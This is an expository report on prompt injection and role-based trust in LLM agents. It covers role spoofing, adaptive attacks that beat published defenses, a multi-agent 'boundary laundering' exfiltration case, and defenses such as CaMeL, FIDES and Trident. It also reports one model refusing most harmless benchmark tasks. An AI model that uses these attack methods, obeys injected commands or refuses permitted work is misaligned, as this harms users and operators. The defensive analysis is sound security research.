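Long agent sessions often need new instructions partway through. Editing the system prompt at the beginning is expensive because the service can no longer reuse its stored processing of the earlier conversation. Since May 2026, developers have been able to add a system message later in the conversation instead. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* gives this saving as the main reason. A later system message also keeps the priority of an operator's instruction, which a user message would not.

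A system message that contains text must normally come after a user message and before Claude's next reply. The API rejects it in most other places, but doesn't check who wrote the text. Anthropic warns developers not to put web pages or raw tool output in a system message, because that would give the text the operator's authority.

The same guide recommends a milder form of promotion for text that a user types while an agent is working. The developer can pass the text on in a system message that says the user sent it. The user's words then arrive under a higher-ranking label, and only the sentence around them shows where they came from. The guide recommends this for most models that accept such system messages, but not for Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5.

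### Advice to developers and practice at OpenAI

Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends putting text from third parties only in tool results, because Claude is trained to be skeptical of instructions there. It also recommends encoding that text in a format like JSON, as does the first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec. Developers should not put their own instructions in tool results, since Claude may ignore them.

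Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends tags such as "instructions" and "context" to help the model tell the parts of a prompt apart. Tags are less secure than JSON because a stranger whose text is placed inside them can type a closing tag. JSON marks the boundaries of that text unambiguously for a program that parses it, but role spoofing inside escaped JSON still worked on Claude Opus 5 in Edelman and colleagues' tests.

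OpenAI also moves some control out of the prompt text. For GPT-5.5, it advises developers to remove descriptions of the output format and use its Structured Outputs feature instead. Anthropic offers a similar feature to developers who had forced a tool call to get a reply in a fixed format. The companies differ more on roles. He and colleagues describe Anthropic's hierarchy as explicitly non-strict, unlike OpenAI's chain of command, and the system message in Anthropic's API belongs to the developer, not the provider.

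### Unaltered records and respected roles

Anthropic's checks verify particular facts about a request, and each leaves other kinds of false structure possible:

| Check | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No prefill | Writing the start of Claude's next reply | Invented assistant messages earlier in the history |
| Signature on thinking | Passing off other text as a thinking block | Imitation reasoning in a user message or tool result |
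| Check on preceding context | Reusing a thinking block after an edit | A role label that was wrong from the start |
| Placement rules | System messages in unexpected positions | A stranger's words in a permitted system message |

Suppose a harness copies a command from a web page into a user message, and Claude reasons about it and replies. On the next request, the harness sends back the same history. The context check passes even though the command is falsely labeled as the user's, because the label was already there when Claude wrote its reasoning and nothing has changed since.

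A model may ignore a message even when its role label is correct. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have learned to resist prompt injections in tool results. The API accepts a genuine system message placed right after a tool result, but Anthropic warns that these models may mistake it for untrusted text and ignore it. For these models, Anthropic advises developers to add the user's words to the user message that carries the tool result, in a separate text block after the result.

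## Should structure carry trust?

Most assistants treat an instruction in a user message as the user's own. The argument for letting a model do this has four premises:

1. Content alone can't show whose instruction a piece of text is.
2. Only the deployer, whoever runs the application, can write genuine role markers.
3. The model follows the markers when the content points the other way.
4. Whoever holds a role has that role's authority over everything in the message.

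If all four are true, a model can safely judge an instruction's source and authority from its place in the structure. AI companies rely on something close to this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude should think and behave, classes someone as an operator (a business that builds on Claude) or a user by their role in the conversation, regardless of what kind of entity they are.

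### What content can show

"Please pay this invoice" has the same words whether the user or a stranger wrote it, so a rule based only on the words can't give the right answer in both cases.

Still, wording often reveals an instruction's source. A command to forward Social Security numbers is out of place at the end of an article about productivity, and OpenAI wants its models to notice it. Some instructions are also harmless no matter who wrote them. If text in a user message claims to come from the operator and tells Claude not to curse, Anthropic says Claude can comply, since it would follow the same instruction from a user.

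But such clues work best against careless attackers. Content can't settle who wrote an instruction, because an attacker who knows the task can write a command that fits it. *Trident* (2026), which presents a defense for agents, includes a benchmark called ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks require the agent to take part of its plan from untrusted text. Only 20 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, another benchmark, require this. Without a defense, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 68.1% of the time on ReplanInject and 34.1% on AgentDojo. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 12.9% and 0.0%. All four models tested did worse on ReplanInject, but the two benchmarks also word their attacks differently, so the tasks may not explain the whole gap.

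### Who can write a genuine marker

If software encodes typed markers as ordinary text, an outsider can't produce a real special token. But about half of the tokenizer configurations that Zhan and colleagues examined let some markers through. An altered chat template can also add an attacker's instruction to the system message, and a harness can copy a stranger's words into a user message.

A defender of the premise can reply that these faults are fixable. Engineers can build a tokenizer that never turns typed text into a marker, however cleverly an attacker writes, but they can't be as certain that a model will resist persuasion.

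Even if the deployer's software works perfectly, a genuine marker proves only that the software put the text in that message, not that the user wrote or even read it.

### Whether the model follows the marker

Experiments on role confusion count against the third premise because they show that models often infer the source of a text partly from its style. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, highlighted Ye and colleagues' conclusion from their results. They called role tags "a formatting trick that became the security architecture" of language models, and expected defenses to keep lagging behind new attacks until models could truly perceive roles.

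The usual reply is that training can make models follow markers more reliably, as it did with IH-Challenge. But measured reliability depends on how hard the testers try to break it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, often using a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defense, using automated methods that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

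The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defenses. Against Spotlighting, which uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text, it rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's standard attacks to above 95% with adapted ones. Against Meta SecAlign, which gives untrusted data its own role, it rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ, which uses reserved delimiters and a filter, failed in every case tested. The automated attacks on trained defenses like these mostly worked by imitating a system message.

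Separate programs that screen text for injections did little better. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. In a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human attackers together succeeded every time.

These attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see a detector's confidence score. The human result also counts a scenario as broken if even one participant succeeded. The 96% rate therefore doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary web page will take over an agent, but it does show that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a model will follow its markers under stronger attacks. The premise holds only partly for current models, and how far it holds depends on the attacker.

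### Authority over everything in a message

A model usually can't check anyone's identity, so a role is a practical substitute. A role can also tie authority to responsibility. Operators must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so they take responsibility for how their products use Claude.

The problem is that people pass on other people's words. Neither company fully accepts the fourth premise. OpenAI denies authority to quoted text and wants the model to treat pasted text as a quotation even if the user hasn't marked where it begins and ends. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to treat documents shared by a user as information. It also says an operator who asks for clearly harmful behavior loses some of Claude's trust.

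A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. A role could set an upper limit on the authority of the text inside a message, so that nothing in a user message outranks the user. How much authority a sentence has within that limit would depend on whether the user is asserting it, quoting it or asking the model to follow it. But the model would have to read the content to determine this, because the role marker alone wouldn't be enough.

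### Four hard cases

Suppose a user pastes an email from a supplier and writes, "Can you deal with this?" The email asks for a change of delivery address and a copy of the customer list. Both requests are in a genuine user message, so the model can't use the role to distinguish them. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude should treat the requests as facts about the email and decide what to do based on the user's own instruction. Changing the address may be what the user meant, but sending the customer list probably isn't. OpenAI wants a model to ask first if the user may not have noticed an instruction or if following it could do irreversible damage.

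Users sometimes want outside text to direct an agent, as when they ask it to follow the steps on a web page. In one of OpenAI's examples, the page is a company wiki with new security procedures, and an attacker has added steps that turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator access. A model couldn't do the task if it gave tool results no authority, but it would carry out the attack if it treated the page as the user's own words. OpenAI wants the model to point out the suspicious steps and ask the user to confirm them.

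This works because the user named a purpose, and the added steps conflict with it. *Trident* contrasts such requests with "Do what Jane's email says", which leaves the whole task to be specified by the email. In that case, no policy can always separate the user's intentions from an attacker's, because the user has stated almost none.

In a third case, an agent is summarizing a building's maintenance log and finds an entry reporting a gas leak, with an instruction to unlock every door. The agent can warn the user immediately without giving the entry any authority, because a warning only passes on information. Anthropic wants Claude to give basic safety information or refer users to emergency services whenever a life is at risk, whatever the operator's instructions.

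Unlocking the doors, however, would go against OpenAI's instructions to its models. OpenAI tells them not to let a claim that people will die change how they interpret higher-ranking rules, and not to exceed the scope they agreed with the user, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. In a real emergency with nobody reading the agent's messages, the doors would therefore stay locked. Under the opposite policy, anyone who could write a log entry could open them. One of ReplanInject's attacks exploits that kind of helpfulness with a false error message whose suggested repair is what the attacker wants. A deployer who wants the agent to unlock the doors could give it permission in advance and connect it to a gas sensor that strangers can't tamper with.

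The last case is a request that one agent relays from another. Anthropic says that a Claude agent directing subagents acts as their operator or user, while anything they send back is only information. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) exploited this arrangement in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. A user asked a main agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One subagent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted a command to email the data to an outside address. The main agent included the database text in its request to a second subagent, which sent both the Slack message and the email.

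The second subagent gave its user's message a user's authority, in line with the fourth premise. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering. It resembles the instruction privilege escalation that He and colleagues found in coding harnesses. To prevent boundary laundering, the software has to record where each part of a message came from, as well as who sent the message last.

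### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection, an attack that makes a database run a visitor's text as a command, dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. It is now rare on websites, largely because developers adopted parameterized queries. In a parameterized query, the program sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before it fills the slot, so the text can't become part of the command.

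Memory safety has a similar history. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to a region of memory than fits there. The excess can overwrite neighboring values that control what the processor does next, so data again becomes instructions. One remedy, ARM's Memory Tagging Extension, attaches tags to regions of memory and has the processor check them.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that the two have a similar fix. A database's grammar separates commands from data, but a language model only predicts the next token, and developers can't enforce that separation through training or labeling.

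He goes too far in saying that a model makes no distinction between instructions and data. Special tokens and rotated input vectors give a model different inputs for the two, and a small transformer can in theory use real markers to identify the source of every message. The comparison with SQL injection also holds for forged special tokens, since the tokenizer can block them.

The analogy fails at a later point, because a database can store a customer's name without understanding it, but a model has to understand an email, including any instructions in it, to summarize it. Sometimes the user also wants those instructions to affect what the agent does. Even a model that always knew the source of a text would have to decide how much influence to give it, which no grammar can determine.

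David C therefore prefers to treat a language model as a "confusable deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. Developers can repair this flaw in an ordinary program, but he argues that with a language model they have to assume the flaw will remain, and so limit the damage it can do.

### Better training and better architecture

OpenAI most clearly supports improving the trained hierarchy. Its chain of command also guides models when instructions leave gaps, particularly agents that have to fill in details. This flexibility is the main advantage of training. A well-trained model could follow the ordinary steps on the wiki page and question the others, without a developer having to anticipate either.

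Some recent models resist attacks well with no other protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. They warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its results may not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

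Nasr and colleagues point out that in research on image classifiers, training against a fixed set of attacks failed, while training that continually searched for new attacks gave meaningful protection. IH-Challenge used the second approach, but human attackers still sometimes succeeded. Even a low success rate could be a problem for an agent that reads text from strangers all day. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

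Wu et al. and Zverev et al. would build the separation into the model, using role vectors or rotated inputs that an attacker can't change by rewording text. Nasr et al. tested neither method, and their results for StruQ and Meta SecAlign don't show whether either would withstand attack, because those two defenses mark only the boundaries of the data. To find out, researchers would need to run equally strong attacks on models that label every token. Even if the labels worked perfectly, they would identify the wiki page as outside data without showing which of its steps the user wanted the agent to follow.

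### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Others would leave the model untrusted and enforce limits in ordinary software. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), these defenses share the idea that an agent shouldn't base its decisions on untrusted data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) says that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. David C recommends a simple version of the rule, in which a model that reads someone's text has only the privileges that person would have.

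CaMeL is the best-known design of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" (2025), building on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide an agent between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, has them summarized and sends the summary to the colleague.
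2. A special interpreter runs the program. When a tool returns the notes, the interpreter stores them in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to a quarantined model, which has no access to tools. This model writes the summary, and the interpreter stores it in another variable.
4. The interpreter tracks where every value came from. It records that the summary depends on the notes.
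5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call and the origins of its data against a security policy. A policy might block an email that contains private data if the recipient has no permission to read that data.

The privileged model writes the program's control flow, which is the choice and order of tool calls, before any untrusted text arrives. If the notes contain a command to email them to a stranger, the quarantined model might repeat the command in its summary or write a misleading one, but it can't add another email to the program.

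This leaves two openings. If the program takes the recipient's address from the notes, an attacker can change the address, and only the security policy can stop the email. If the program has branches, such as one that creates a reminder when the notes mention a deadline, the notes can also determine which branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering.

CaMeL resembles a parameterized query, because the program is written first and the untrusted data fills slots in it. But it still depends on structure, because the privileged model trusts whatever arrives as the user's request. A harness that puts untrusted text there defeats the separation. In the Slack attack, all three agents ran CaMeL, and each kept the database text away from its own privileged model until the main agent put that text into the next agent's request.

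Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by using separate channels between agents for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their benchmark, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the two channels.

### What CaMeL costs

In the tests that *Trident* reports, CaMeL stopped every attack but prevented the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. Without any attack, it reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 82.5% to 42.3% for GPT-4.1 and from 86.6% to 46.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows results under attack. In each cell, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed comes first, followed by the attack success rate:

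| Benchmark and model | No defense | CaMeL | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 56.9% / 34.1% | 46.4% / 0.0% | 64.0% / 0.1% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% / 0.0% | 50.8% / 0.0% | 82.4% / 0.0% |
| ReplanInject, GPT-4.1 | 20.2% / 68.1% | 9.8% / 0.0% | 54.2% / 4.1% |
| ReplanInject, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% / 12.9% | 8.8% / 0.0% | 64.4% / 3.4% |

On AgentDojo, attacks had already made the undefended GPT-4.1 fail many tasks, so adding CaMeL lowered its task success by only about 10 more points. CaMeL lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's task success by 36 points without preventing any attacks, because the model already resisted all of them without it.

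ReplanInject is especially hard for CaMeL because the privileged model has to write its program before any model reads the text that should determine the plan. GPT-4.1 completed the task in 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, the security policy blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 the quarantined model failed to extract the information the program needed. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most defenses can't support tasks that depend on context.

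The size of the loss varies between studies. *AgentSys* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini completed about 30% of harmless AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and used 6.09 million tokens, more than with any other defense in the comparison. But *AgentSys* and *Trident* present competing systems, and their researchers had less reason to get the best results from CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's inventors, measured a smaller but still substantial loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents. The loss averaged 21.6 points across five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Their tests left out security policies, which would have blocked more calls.

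CaMeL also needs careful setup. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes code to process output it hasn't seen. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, notes that CaMeL assumes a trustworthy request and correct security policies, and that information can still leak through side channels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python make plans hard to verify before they run.

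### Letting some data influence the plan

Some newer systems let untrusted text influence the plan in limited ways. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces policies based on those labels. FIDES can hide a tool's output from the planning model and let a separate model answer questions about that output.

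*Trident* uses three models: one plans, one reads untrusted text, and one writes the security policy from trusted information alone. The planner can send the reader a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains an invoice, but free text stays hidden from the planner. An ordinary program checks every model's output and counts the bits of information the planner receives. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit.

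If the planner can receive at most β bits from answers and σ bits from signals such as failed calls, the researchers prove that an attacker can choose among at most

2^(β + σ)

different sequences of actions. With ten yes-or-no answers and no other signals, the limit is 1,024. The typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits from answers and 5 to 10 from other signals, and even the low end of those ranges allows about 17 million sequences. The formula therefore limits how many paths an attacker can choose from, but it doesn't limit the harm any of them can do. One bit is enough for a disaster if it selects a harmful action that the policy allows.

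When the policy doesn't cover an action, the software asks the user. The Trident results in the table assume that the user approves everything. If the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's action, no attack on ReplanInject succeeds. But only 5.7% to 8.8% of the requests showed such an action, so the user has to spot them among many others. OpenAI warns that too many confirmations can train people to approve everything automatically.

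Approvals also explain much of the difference between systems. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES completed 3.3% of attacked ReplanInject tasks on its own and 75.2% when the user could approve blocked actions, more than Trident did. Both systems complete these tasks by leaving the hardest decisions to a person.

### Asking for more evidence when more is at stake

A model could also treat structure as one piece of evidence about who wants an action, and require more evidence for riskier actions. Anthropic comes closest to this view, telling Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm of an instruction increases. If a user message contains unverified text presented as coming from the operator, Claude should normally give it only a user's level of trust, but can be less wary if following the text would make Claude more cautious. OpenAI similarly tells models to ask before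 taking an action with serious consequences if the source of an instruction is unclear.

A simple calculation shows how the standard of evidence would rise. Let p be the probability that the user wants an action, B the benefit if they do, and L the loss if they don't. Acting is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (B + L).

If the possible benefit and loss are equal, p has to be above 50%. If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, p has to be above 99%. A genuine user marker might be enough evidence for drafting a reply but not for emptying a bank account. If p is below the threshold, the agent can ask the user.

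This approach handles the hard cases better than a fixed ranking of roles. The agent needs little evidence to pass on a warning about a gas leak, but much more to unlock the doors. However, the calculation is only as good as the model's estimate of p, and attackers write text to raise that estimate. They can also split a large action into small ones, as in *Trident*'s example of several payments that each stay under a limit but together exceed it.

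Several clues also add little if one attacker can forge them all. A stranger's message can have a user marker, a natural style and a plausible explanation if a harness has copied it into a user turn. For example, the automatic reviewer in Codex mistook another agent's message for the user's approval. Evidence is worth more when it comes from a source the attacker can't write to, such as a company database or a separate window where the user gives confirmation.

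Software outside the model can enforce part of this approach. In *Trident*'s main example, a user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay from the team account. The policy allows one payment of at most $5,000 to one of three vendors the company already has on file. The email can influence which vendor the agent pays, but it can't add a new account or raise the limit. It can still contain a false invoice for $4,900, which the model or the user would have to notice.
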